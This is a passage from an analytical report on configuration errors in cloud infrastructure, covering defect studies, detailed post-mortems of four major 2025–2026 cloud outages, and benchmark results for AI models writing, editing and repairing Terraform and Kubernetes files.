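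According to Zhang and colleagues, a checker would need information from the running cluster, not just the files, to catch errors in five of the categories that no tool covers. These five, which include missing dependencies and wrong storage, account for 233 defects, or 32%. In one example, a team wanted to run copies of a program on several machines, but the file requested storage that didn't let several machines write at once.

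The other two uncovered categories, incorrect Helming and orphanism, needed only new rules. The researchers wrote one for each and put them into a checker called ConShifu, which flagged 381 possible defects in 124 active projects. They reported 44 of these, received 33 replies, and had 26 confirmed. Developers rejected four reports because they had intentionally left the missing values for users to supply, which was not clear from the file alone.

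ConShifu also shows that a new rule can make a legal value illegal. Once the shop writes down a minimum of two copies, "replicas: 1" becomes illegal. The 40% from Yin and colleagues therefore depends partly on how many rules people had written by 2011. A company can raise its own percentage by writing more rules, but those rules cover only mistakes that someone anticipated.

The sample probably contains too few intent errors, because projects such as Argo CD and Jaeger publish files for strangers to install and let them decide how many copies to run or who may see which data. A model makes those choices when it edits one company's repository. Four-fifths of the projects also had five or fewer defects each, so a few projects supplied much of the data. The records run to March 2024, so AI assistants may have helped write some of the latest files, and the researchers did not separate these out.

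### Configuration among all causes of outages

Even if checks caught every configuration error, outages would continue for other reasons. The benefit to a company would depend on what share of its failures configuration errors cause, and the available figures for that share are old or indirect.

Jim Gray's 1986 study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers found that operators caused 42% of failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues reported very similar percentages at two of the three services they studied. More than half of the operator failures at those two services were configuration errors, so configuration caused at least a fifth of all their failures. Such shares can change quickly. In 1989 Gray attributed only 15% of Tandem's outages to operations and 55% to software, although he assigned causes differently from Oppenheimer and colleagues.

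In slides presenting their study, Yin and colleagues attribute 31% of customer-reported problems to configuration, 20% to hardware and 15% to software bugs. Xu and colleagues, citing the same study, give 27% for support cases at a storage company. They also mention a report that misconfiguration was the second most important cause of failures at one of Google's main services. A support case is often much less serious than an outage, so a percentage of support cases can't be used as a percentage of outages.

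Newer collections of incidents could settle the question but haven't yet. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gathers 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian to test how well AI models diagnose failures. It lists configuration errors among the causes, alongside software bugs, exhausted resources and failures that spread from one service to another, but does not count the incidents each one caused.

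Any such count would be skewed toward Atlassian, which supplied 429 of the reports, or 45%. Tran and colleagues left out Amazon's cloud because it had published only 17 reports, and dropped CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports gave too little detail. They also removed individual reports that lacked a cause or a remedy. The remaining reports are public accounts from these five companies, which may have omitted causes they preferred not to disclose.

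Several of the largest cloud outages of 2026 began with physical damage or failing equipment. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, a cooling failure at an Amazon site in the eastern United States, and an underground cable fault that cut power to a Google data center in London. A journalist picked these ten outages for their size, so the list can't show what percentage of outages each cause accounts for, but it does show that some large outages have nothing to do with who writes the configuration files. Haranas also cites a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000.

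The categories overlap, though. In London, the power failed first, but Google also blamed misconfigured logic in the equipment that handles a loss of power, so a researcher could count the outage under power or configuration. Oppenheimer and colleagues would have chosen power, because they assigned each failure to the first component that went wrong.

That convention hides a class of intent errors. Google's London region has three zones, and the cable fault cut power to one of them. If the shop's specification had put all three copies of the payment service in that zone, the shop would have lost all three, and the incident report would have listed the cable fault, rather than the specification, as the cause.

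## What public cloud outage reports show about where failures start

The biggest cloud companies also publish longer accounts of their worst outages, often minute by minute. Unlike a list with one cause per outage, these accounts show how a small change became a large failure. Readers can use them to work out whether the specification was wrong or software mishandled a correct one. Four of the best documented outages hit Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare between June 2025 and February 2026. In all four, software was automatically applying stored descriptions to live machines.

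An error can enter at several points between someone's intent and the system's actual state. The desired state may be wrong, meaning that the specification contains something nobody wanted. Software may also mistranslate a correct specification into machine-readable form, or misapply it, for example by using an outdated version. If most of the risk is in the specification, most outages should begin with a wrong desired state.

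### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks every request to a Google Cloud service to confirm that the sender has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota, a limit on how much of a service a customer may use. Each region (a group of data centers in one area) runs its own copies of the program, which read the permission and quota policies from a database in that region. Google copies every policy change to all regions almost at once, because it manages quotas globally.

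Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company whose checkout system was disrupted by the outage, reprints Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google released new Service Control code that added quota checks. It released the code region by region, which should have let engineers catch a fault before it spread. But only a policy change could trigger the faulty code, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the fault to a land mine that nobody stepped on while Google was laying it.

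Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control's new code crashed when it tried to read a value from a blank field. The program restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a red button, and engineers had turned the code off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

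The monitoring company ThousandEyes measured the outage from outside. Its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that requests to Fitbit timed out or failed in some places and succeeded in others, while requests to Spotify consistently returned the error for missing authorization. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a denial of permission instead of crashing. Google's report mentions only crashes, so this is a guess from the symptoms, but a plausible one, because how a blank field is interpreted depends on the program reading it.

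The desired state was wrong, since nobody meant to leave the fields blank. But the blanks took down Google's services only because the code couldn't handle them, and Google's explanation focuses on the code, which lacked error handling and a feature flag (a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time). Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault stayed hidden in production for two weeks. A flag would have helped only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while few projects were using the new code.

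### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives requests for its customers' websites at more than 200 locations, called edge sites, and passes them on to the right servers. When a customer changes a rule about which server handles which page, software called the control plane accepts the change and translates it into metadata, an internal description. The servers at the edge sites, called the data plane, then load the metadata. The desired state therefore exists in two versions, one that the customer wrote and one that Microsoft's software generated from it.

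Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reprints Microsoft's final review from an affected company's status page. In it, Microsoft traces the outage to how its control plane translated customers' changes. Two different versions of the control plane handled a particular sequence of these changes and produced metadata that the edge servers couldn't process safely. Microsoft describes the customers' changes as "valid and non-malicious". Its tests before release had not covered every feature across a mixture of versions.

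A protection system called ConfigShield stood between the control plane and the edge sites. It released each change in stages, starting outside production, and moved on only if the servers stayed healthy. The whole process normally took five to ten minutes, with about a minute between stages. On 29 October it went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The control plane generates the incompatible metadata |
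| 15:36 | Servers in the pre-production stage load it and report that they are healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have it |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | ConfigShield detects the crashes and blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | Servers are crashing at edge sites worldwide |
| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts engineers, who begin to investigate |
| 17:40 | Engineers start sending out a repaired configuration |
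| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

The metadata took about five minutes to crash a server but only about three to spread from pre-production to most of the world. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains why the crash was delayed. A server loaded the new configuration, began using it for visitors' requests and reported success. It freed the old configuration's memory only after that, and the bug was in the code that tracked whether that memory was still in use. ConfigShield's health checks were accurate because the servers were still healthy when it ran them.

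After each successful rollout, the system saved the configuration as the "last known good" copy for rollbacks. This rollout had counted as successful, so the saved copy now contained the metadata that was causing the crashes. For the sake of stability, engineers removed the harmful entries from the latest copy by hand instead of returning to an older one. Each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours. Customers had trouble connecting for more than eight hours in all.

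InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes a preliminary Microsoft review that blamed the 29 October outage on a software defect "that allowed deployments to bypass safety validations". The fuller accounts from November and December describe no bypass that day; the metadata passed every stage. A bypass had happened on 9 October, when ConfigShield stopped some incompatible metadata and engineers then pushed it past the safeguards during a manual clean-up. That incident affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

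The December account deserves more trust because it came after there had been seven weeks to investigate, and it separates the two incidents. The difference also matters for judging safeguards. Validation ran and found nothing, so making sure it always runs, the obvious remedy if the change had bypassed it, would have made no difference.

Microsoft has since had trouble with premature health signals again. According to its *Azure status history*, during an update on 30 September 2026, some network gateways counted as healthy before they had recovered their configuration. The update therefore moved on to their backups, and some customers lost the connection between their own networks and Azure. This time the last known good copies were sound. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their configuration, the gateways loaded their locally stored copies and reconnected.

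### Amazon DynamoDB, 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which converts names into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon has to keep updating DynamoDB's entries as machines fail or it adds new ones. Because there are hundreds of thousands of entries, it uses software to do this.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs. The DNS Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a plan listing what share of the traffic each address should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan to the directory. The Planner therefore writes the specification, and the Enactor is the reconciler. Amazon runs three Enactors independently in separate sets of data centers so that the work continues if one fails.

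Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the one in use. It checks only once, at the start. Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow and kept having to retry its updates. With invented plan numbers, the sequence looked like this:

```
slow Enactor                   fast Enactor                    DNS entry follows
finds plan 10 newer than 9                                     plan 9
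keeps retrying                 checks and applies plan 50      plan 50
applies plan 10                                                plan 10
                               deletes very old plans,         nothing
                               including plan 10
```

Deleting the plan in use removed every address from DynamoDB's main entry for Northern Virginia, so programs there could no longer use it to make new connections to the database. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, which stopped every Enactor from applying later plans. People had to repair the entry by hand, even though a reconciler should be good at repairing this sort of damage, as the Kubernetes controller is at replacing a missing copy of the payment service.

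This can happen even if every plan is correct. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reproduced the failure in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check every possible order of events. His model has one Planner and two Enactors. The active plan always survives if an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in one indivisible action, but if other events can occur between those steps, the checker finds a sequence that deletes it. Demirbas explains that designers split such work into steps so that every Enactor doesn't have to wait for the slowest.

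The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m., but other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relies on DynamoDB to keep a lease on each one, which records that the server is managed and available. The leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and were queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but customers could not reliably start new machines until 1:50 p.m.

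Another failure came from automation that acted on wrong information about the actual state. Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests across machines, test those machines and stop using any that fail. Some sound new machines failed the tests because their network settings had not fully arrived. The automation removed them, restored them when they passed the next test, and then removed them again. Engineers had to turn off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. to get the healthy capacity back. A reconciler can do damage even with a correct specification if its data about the live system is wrong.

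### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it will receive traffic for them. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, visitors can no longer find a route to the customer.

Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes they no longer want there, and employees did this by hand. As part of a program to make its changes safer, Cloudflare wrote a task that would run regularly, ask the central address database which prefixes were waiting for deletion, and delete them. In Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the company published the faulty code. Setting aside the surrounding lines, the difference between the request the task sent and one that would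 have worked was tiny:

```
sent:      /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
needed:    /v1/prefixes?pending_delete=true
```

The server checked for a value after "pending_delete" and found an empty string. It limited the list to prefixes awaiting deletion only if the value wasn't empty, so it returned every customer prefix, and the task treated them all as prefixes to delete. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took this for the familiar mistake of forgetting to limit a database query. On a closer reading, he concluded that the programmers had included the limit, but the two programs used different conventions for expressing it.

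Cloudflare had reviewed and tested the feature. The tests followed the steps a customer would take to manage prefixes, and they passed, but they didn't cover a task changing customers' data without a customer's request. The staging environment didn't expose the bug either, because its mock data was too different from real data.

The task started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare began responding at 18:13, after errors appeared on the website for its public DNS service, and an engineer shut the task down at 18:46. By then the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours.

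Recovery depended on how far the deletion had gone for each customer. Many could announce their prefixes again from Cloudflare's website, and engineers restored others, bringing back about 800 prefixes by around 20:20. For the remaining 300 or so, the edge servers had also lost the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network, and they finished at 23:03. The outage lasted just over five hours by the company's timeline, although its text gives six hours and seven minutes.

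The desired state was correct when the task began, but the task misapplied it. Cloudflare stored what customers had asked for in the same database as the network's working state, so the deletions also destroyed part of the specification. A reconciler following that database would have treated the missing prefixes as unwanted. Engineers couldn't compare the network with a separate record of customers' requests, so they had to work from snapshots of the database.

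### Whether the specification was at fault

| Outage | Desired state | What had checked the change | How fast it spread | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Wrong: a policy had blank fields, which the code reading it couldn't handle | A region-by-region rollout of the code; Google mentions no check on the policy | To every region within seconds | Engineers switched off the new code within 40 minutes |
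| Azure Front Door | Mistranslated: valid customer changes became incompatible metadata | Health checks at each rollout stage, which all passed | To most edge sites in about four minutes | An automatic block stopped further changes, and engineers edited the saved copy by hand |
| DynamoDB | Misapplied: an old plan replaced a newer one, and clean-up deleted it | One check that the plan was newer, which had gone out of date | At once, within one region | Engineers restored the DNS entries by hand after about two and a half hours |
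| Cloudflare | Misapplied: a clean-up task acted on every prefix, not only those awaiting deletion | Code review, tests and a staging environment, none of which covered the case | About 22 prefixes a minute | An engineer shut down the task after 50 minutes |

A perfect specification would have prevented only the Google outage, and the faulty code would still have failed at the next blank field. At Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, people or software had recorded the correct desired state, but the programs that read or applied it failed. These losses fall under E, the term for reconciler faults in the expected-loss formula. Most of the bugs in formally verified software were also outside the part that had been proven correct.

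The risk therefore does not always sit in the specification. For a company deciding whether to let a model write its configuration files, this means that careful review can't prevent every outage. If a model had written one of the customer changes that set off the Azure outage, the change would have been valid and a careful reviewer would have approved it, but Front Door would still have failed.

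But E also depends on who writes the specification and how much they write. Tiwari and colleagues note that hidden bugs can go undetected through testing and a slow rollout until a specific combination of traffic or configuration changes triggers them. Google's bug stayed dormant for two weeks until a policy change triggered it, and Microsoft's required a particular sequence of changes across two versions. If AI raises N, the number of changes, it will also produce more combinations that nobody has tried. Losses from the reconciler could then rise even if every new specification were correct. None of the four reports lets us estimate by how much.

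The way programs handled missing information made two of the outages worse. Google's code crashed on a blank field, and Cloudflare's server treated an empty value as a request for everything. Amazon's customer support site had a related problem during the DynamoDB outage. Its designers had set it to bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Programmers often plan for a missing response but overlook the possibility of a wrong one. If a model leaves something out of a specification, the result therefore depends on whether downstream programs handle the omission sensibly.

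Deletion played a part in three of the four outages. Microsoft's servers crashed while clearing out old memory, Amazon's Enactor deleted a plan that looked obsolete, and Cloudflare's task deleted prefixes still in use. Hochstein calls clean-up inherently dangerous because people are rarely completely sure that something is no longer in use, but he says leaving everything in place is risky too. Pruning in GitOps has the same difficulty.

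The Cloudflare case also complicates the line between writing specifications and executing them. Tuber and Trumic call the faulty part a "piece of configuration", but it was a program that deleted things on a schedule. Someone counting outages by the companies' own labels would classify it as configuration. A model limited to editing records of which prefixes customers want couldn't have introduced this bug. If it is also allowed to write the tasks that act on those records, it is writing part of the reconciler, and the argument that it can't touch the live system no longer holds.

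Fast rollouts made all these faults harder to contain, but the companies had reasons for them. Microsoft says customers of services like Front Door expect a change to take effect worldwide within five to ten minutes. Google treated near-instant copying of quota policies as a business need. Hochstein wonders whether spreading such data gradually might cause a different outage later, when regions have different values for a customer's quota. The companies' later fixes mostly make rollouts slower and add safeguards.

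### How far four reports can be trusted as a sample

Four outages are enough to establish that a large failure can happen with a correct specification, but too few to estimate how often that happens. If wrong specifications caused half of all large cloud outages, a random sample of four would still have a 5 in 16 (31%) chance of including no more than one outage with that cause. These four also aren't a random sample, since they are unusually large and well documented.

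The companies' publication rules also favor causes that affect many customers. AWS promises a public summary only when an incident has broad and significant impact, such as the failure of a large share of a service's infrastructure, and its list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025. Microsoft commits to publishing reviews of the incidents with the broadest impact, such as those that hit several services in several regions. A bug in a provider's shared software easily meets these tests because it affects thousands of customers at once. If the shop sets its payment service to run as one copy and can't take payments for an hour, no cloud provider will write a report, because the failure affects only that shop. Published reports therefore probably understate the share of failures that start with a wrong specification.

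Smaller incidents do include such errors. One of the reports that Tran and colleagues collected concerns a Gmail failure on 27 April 2022. Google's engineers had changed a configuration to improve performance, but the change harmed how Gmail handled traffic. Some customers' mail arrived late, and Gmail turned away some incoming messages with a request to try again. Rolling back the change restored service within an hour and five minutes. From Google's short description, this looks like an intent error. Many of the raw reports in the collection contain only a statement that the company had resolved the problem.

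The reports also leave out the changes that went well. Hochstein asks how often Google makes policy changes like the one on 12 June, and whether this was the first since the new code arrived. If it was, the code failed the first time it could have, but if thousands of others had gone through safely, the blank fields were a rare accident. Google's report doesn't include this history, so nobody outside the company can calculate p, the chance that a change is wrong.

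Each report is also the company's own account, sometimes written in a hurry. Google published its report within two days, and Hochstein doubts that anyone can learn much about an incident that quickly. He also objects to explanations that list what the engineers failed to do, such as adding a feature flag, because these explanations make the engineers look careless without showing why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The reports are more reliable on the sequence of events, which the machines record, than on why people built the systems that way.

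None of the four companies says whether AI wrote the faulty part. Their reports identify the component that failed but generally not who or what wrote it. This omission matters most for Google's outage, the only case with a wrong desired state. According to ThousandEyes, Google at first described the trigger as an invalid automated update. In its full report, Google says only that a policy change entered the database and that it afterwards froze "manual policy pushes". The blank fields could have come from an employee, a customer, an ordinary script or an AI model.

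Software wrote the specifications in two of the other cases, but nothing in the reports suggests that AI was involved. Amazon's DNS Planner constantly produces new plans, and Microsoft's control plane generates metadata from every customer change. Both companies had already given up human review of each specification at this level because there are far too many. They relied on automatic checks, which missed the fault in each case.

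To model the Amazon outage, Demirbas asked ChatGPT to translate a model by Waqas Younas into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as a single indivisible action. The failure could not occur in that version, so a checker would have found nothing wrong with the design that had taken down DynamoDB. Demirbas already knew the failure was real, so he could tell that the translation had lost something, and he split the action into its three steps.

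## How well AI models write and repair configuration in controlled tests

Like Demirbas, researchers who test AI-written configuration know the correct answer in advance. They set tasks, have a model write or change the files, and count how many are correct. The tests give an estimate of p, the chance that a change is wrong, which the outage reports couldn't provide. They also show how many of the wrong files an automatic check would stop. Both figures depend on what the researchers count as correct.

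### Scoring by deployability and by intent

Researchers can score a file by whether the tools accept it. A Terraform file usually passes if it parses, uses only settings that exist, and produces a plan without errors. Some researchers also create the resources it describes, often in a simulated cloud. This scoring takes little work because the same program can check any file without information about what the user wanted.

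Scoring by intent compares the file with the request. For every task, someone must first write down what a correct answer has to contain, such as a database that only the payment program can reach. The edit that cut the shop's payment service to one copy would get full marks for deployability, but it would fail an intent test only if the test's author had thought to require a spare copy.

AI-written configuration can deploy successfully without doing what the user intended or being secure. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes IaCGen, a 2025 experiment in which models received feedback from attempted deployments and tried again. Many more of their files then deployed, but far fewer matched the users' intent or met security requirements than deployed. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) similarly reports that, for seven models on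 17 Terraform scenarios, none of valid syntax, a working plan and good security reliably predicted the others.

### Writing files from a description

Much of this research builds on IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. It has 458 plain-English requests for infrastructure on Amazon's cloud, each with its own intent test. At the time, GPT-4 got 19.36% of them right on the first try, compared with 86.6% on Python programming tasks, according to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026).

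Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, gave the same requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classified its mistakes. They first had to repair the benchmark, because 117 of its 458 intent tests contained errors or rejected legitimate alternatives to the reference solution. Faulty tests therefore probably caused some of the failures in earlier scores. These flaws also show that people find it hard to write down intent precisely, even for a single small request.

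With the corrected tests, 288 of GPT-4o's 458 files failed the technical stage, in which Terraform loads the file and creates a plan. Another 46 passed that stage but did not meet the request, and 124 (27%) were correct.

The technical failures produced 774 error messages, of which only 12 concerned basic syntax. Nearly all the rest were schema errors, where the file broke Terraform's rules about which settings each kind of resource must or may have. The most common, with 326 cases, was a setting that Terraform doesn't allow. The researchers searched the release notes of Terraform's Amazon plug-in and found that only 17 of these settings had ever been valid. GPT-4o had apparently made up the other 309, and invented settings are as easy to catch as the shop's "replcas: 5".

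The intent errors were harder to catch. Of the 42 that the researchers classified, the model chose the wrong kind of resource in 14, left out a necessary one in 12, used an outdated kind in 10, and set up the right kind incorrectly in 6. One request was for "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's service for running Kafka, software that passes streams of messages between programs through servers called brokers.

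```
generated:   resource "aws_msk_cluster" ...
requested:   resource "aws_msk_serverless_cluster" ...
```

Amazon offers both kinds of cluster, and Terraform accepted the generated file. In an ordinary cluster, the customer chooses the servers and pays for them even when they are idle. In a serverless cluster, Amazon adjusts the capacity as needed. Checking the file alone could not have revealed the mistake, because many companies want an ordinary cluster. The request was also inconsistent, since a customer doesn't choose the number of brokers in a serverless cluster. A colleague would probably have asked which requirement mattered more.

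Another of the researchers' examples may not be an error. The request was for a web server environment in Elastic Beanstalk, an Amazon service that runs web applications. GPT-4o left out the line that sets the environment's type to "WebServer", so its file failed the intent test. But Terraform uses that value by default, so the customer would have received the right environment.

Nekrasov and colleagues then supplied the model with material from Terraform's documentation along with each request. In the simplest version, a program searched the documentation for similar passages. In the graph version, it used those passages to identify the relevant kinds of resource, then looked up their settings in a structured database. The version with the best overall score also used descriptions written by a language model to find relevant optional settings. The results below are for 457 requests:

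| Material supplied | Failed the technical stage | Valid but missed the request | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 (63%) | 46 (10%) | 124 (27%) |
| Similar passages | 136 (30%) | 81 (18%) | 240 (53%) |
| Graph of settings | 90 (20%) | 100 (22%) | 267 (58%) |
| Graph with added descriptions | 77 (17%) | 94 (21%) | 286 (63%) |

The best version cut p in the loss formula, the share of files that were wrong, from 73% to 37%. But most of the errors it removed were ones that Terraform's own checks would have caught. If those checks had been the only safeguard, d, the share of wrong files caught, would have fallen from 86% to 45%, and the number of wrong files getting through would have roughly doubled, from 46 to 94.

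That doesn't make the documentation harmful, because the number of files that met the request more than doubled too. Among files that passed the technical stage, the share that missed the request hardly changed, from 27% with no documentation to 25% with the best version. A company that merged every valid file would get about one unsuitable file in four either way, but it would merge more files with the documentation.

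The documentation lists the settings that exist but not which ones a customer needs, which probably explains why it helped so much more with technical errors than with intent. It may still have helped a little with intent. On the 134 requests for which GPT-4o wrote valid files both with and without similar passages, the passages significantly improved its intent score. The graph produced no significant improvement in the equivalent comparison.

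The 46 intent errors in the first row are also a minimum, because files that failed the technical stage were not tested for intent and could have had intent errors too.

Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, divided the work among eight agents. These include one that plans the infrastructure, one that writes the Terraform files, and others that check security, estimate costs or test the result in a sandbox. When a check fails, the system turns the error into a small, specific edit and tries again. On IaC-Eval, GPT-5 scored 12.5% when it saw only a few examples, 54.9% when it also received hints from similar solved tasks, and 74.0% with the full system. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.2%, 43.6% and 60.1% in the same three setups. Removing the sandbox lowered GPT-5's score to 56.9%, a larger drop than removing any other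 part caused.

These figures need confirmation because the caption of the main results table still labels the full system's scores "placeholder values", although the same scores appear in the text and other tables.

The researchers also had an AI model judge the answers. In the simplest setup, it accepted 68% of GPT-5's answers, but only 12.5% passed the benchmark. With the full system, it accepted 94%, and 74% passed. Some of the gap may come from overly strict intent tests, but the AI judge probably also approved many files that would not have worked.

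*Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write Kubernetes configuration that is small enough to run on a laptop. Such a model could suit companies that are not allowed to send their configuration to an outside provider. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept only those that passed automatic checks. On 200 test requests, 183 of the small model's files (91.5%) passed the same checks. Most of the improvement came from stricter instructions and a higher limit on answer length, which together raised the score from 82% to 91% without further training.

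The checks covered syntax, Kubernetes' schema, a few links between objects and the most serious security faults. None compared the file with the request, so a file that set three copies when the prompt said five would have passed. The test requests also came from the same artificial source as the training examples. Kozachok and colleagues say the result shows that the method is feasible but does not show that it works on real production files.

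### Changing one value in an existing file

Once a company has its configuration files, much of the work is making small edits to them. Davineni tested Claude Sonnet 5, as the frontier model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as a smaller one, on 83 edits to Kubernetes files. Each edit had a known right answer, such as a new memory limit for one program. In two of the three methods tested, the model either rewrote the whole file or wrote a diff, a list of lines to remove and add that a patch program then applies. In the third, a span edit, ordinary code makes the change, and this is the method Davineni recommends. Each model had 415 runs with each method.

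| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 97.6% right | 2.4% right |
| Write a diff, applied strictly | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Write a diff, with up to two retries | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Span edit by ordinary code | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the test gave the code the correct field and value. A model could have chosen the wrong ones, so this result needs careful interpretation.

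The diffs failed mostly because the models got the line numbers wrong, so Davineni applied Sonnet's diffs again with more tolerant tools. GNU patch applied 96% of them, but 14% of all the diffs changed the wrong place or damaged a neighboring setting without causing an error. This can happen when several programs in a file have the same processor setting with identical lines around it, and the patch raises the wrong program's share. The resulting file is valid, and the change looks plausible. A more cautious tool, which applied a diff only if its lines matched exactly one place, applied 67.5% correctly and misapplied none.

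Sonnet's few faulty rewrites came from six of the edits, and on five of those, some runs dropped the field that Sonnet was supposed to change. In the two tasks that changed the number of copies, only six of the ten runs were right. Ten runs are too few to generalize from, but the shop would have reason to worry, because Kubernetes defaults to one copy if the "replicas" line disappears from the shop's file.

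Davineni tested the span edit on targets it should have refused, such as a missing field or two objects with the same name. It refused all of them except values defined by reference to another line. For those, it changed the wrong line.

About 80 of the 83 edits were in a single file from a demonstration online shop, and Davineni built the span-edit tool, so the results may not carry over to other companies' files. A low score in such a test can also reflect the setup rather than the model. Davineni found that Sonnet had scored 2.4% instead of 97.6% on whole-file rewriting because an early limit on answer length had cut its files short.

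*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) sets larger tasks. A model receives a whole infrastructure codebase with a detailed request, and its edits must pass unit tests, small programs that each check one requirement. The tests check for the right resources, permissions and connections, so they measure whether the edits match the intent only as far as the test writers specified it.

### Repairing a faulty file

In a repair test, the model starts with a file that has a known fault. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) took 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files from the test suite of Checkov, a security scanner. Each file broke a different Checkov rule. A repair counted only if the file still parsed, the original warning disappeared, and no new warnings appeared.

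One Terraform file described machines with unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this change:

```
fault:           the disks are not encrypted
model's edit:    associate_public_ip_address = false    (was true)
needed:          root_block_device { encrypted = true }
```

The edit looks like a security improvement because it removes the machines' public internet addresses, but it leaves the disks unencrypted. A reviewer who knew only that the model had fixed a security problem might approve it. The edit would also cut off any customers who reached the machines at those addresses, and Chauhan's test for new faults would not detect this because it compares only scanner warnings. In this case, the check for the original warning caught the unencrypted disks, and the model encrypted them on its second attempt.

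Chauhan tried three approaches on every file. The first prompt asked the model to fix the security fault without naming it. The second named the rule and the affected resource, and required an answer in a fixed format. The third began with the second prompt and then gave the model the scanner's results after each failure, for up to three attempts. These are the shares of Terraform files repaired:

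| Model | Fault not named | Fault named | With scanner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

All of these repairs parsed, so a syntax check would have caught none of the failures. The scores in the first column depend partly on whether the model guessed which weakness Chauhan had in mind. A file can have several, and a model that fixed another real one would still fail.

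Surprisingly, naming the fault lowered the scores. Chauhan suggests that the answer format caused errors, because the model had to pack the whole file into one field. Models told which resource was at fault may also have fixed only that one and left the same fault elsewhere in the file. The results were different for Kubernetes files, which are simpler. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with every approach, and Maverick improved from 45% to 95% when the prompt named the fault.

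Feedback clearly helped Opus, which repaired 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third. But Checkov, the scanner that supplied the feedback, also scored the repairs, so the 92% repair rate measures how often Opus could pass Checkov's checks. Checkov's test suite is public, so the models may have seen its files in training.

*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 13,495 faults in 10,000 Kubernetes files. The researchers counted a fault as corrected if the new file matched Kubernetes' schema and three scanners no longer reported a problem. When GPT-5.4 received only the faulty file, it corrected 44% of the faults, and about 30% of the results weren't readable as Kubernetes files. When the prompt named the type of fault, it corrected 90%, and adding a description of the fault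 raised that by less than a percentage point. The score reached 98.6% when the researchers added Kubecurity, a rule-based program that repairs the file's structure before and after the model works on it.

The repairs also created new faults. GPT-5.4 introduced 519 when the prompt named the fault type and 79 with Kubecurity. Ghorab and colleagues say that describing the fault also greatly reduced the number of new ones. But for five of the six models, they give the same number for that experiment as for the one with no information, which looks like a copying error.

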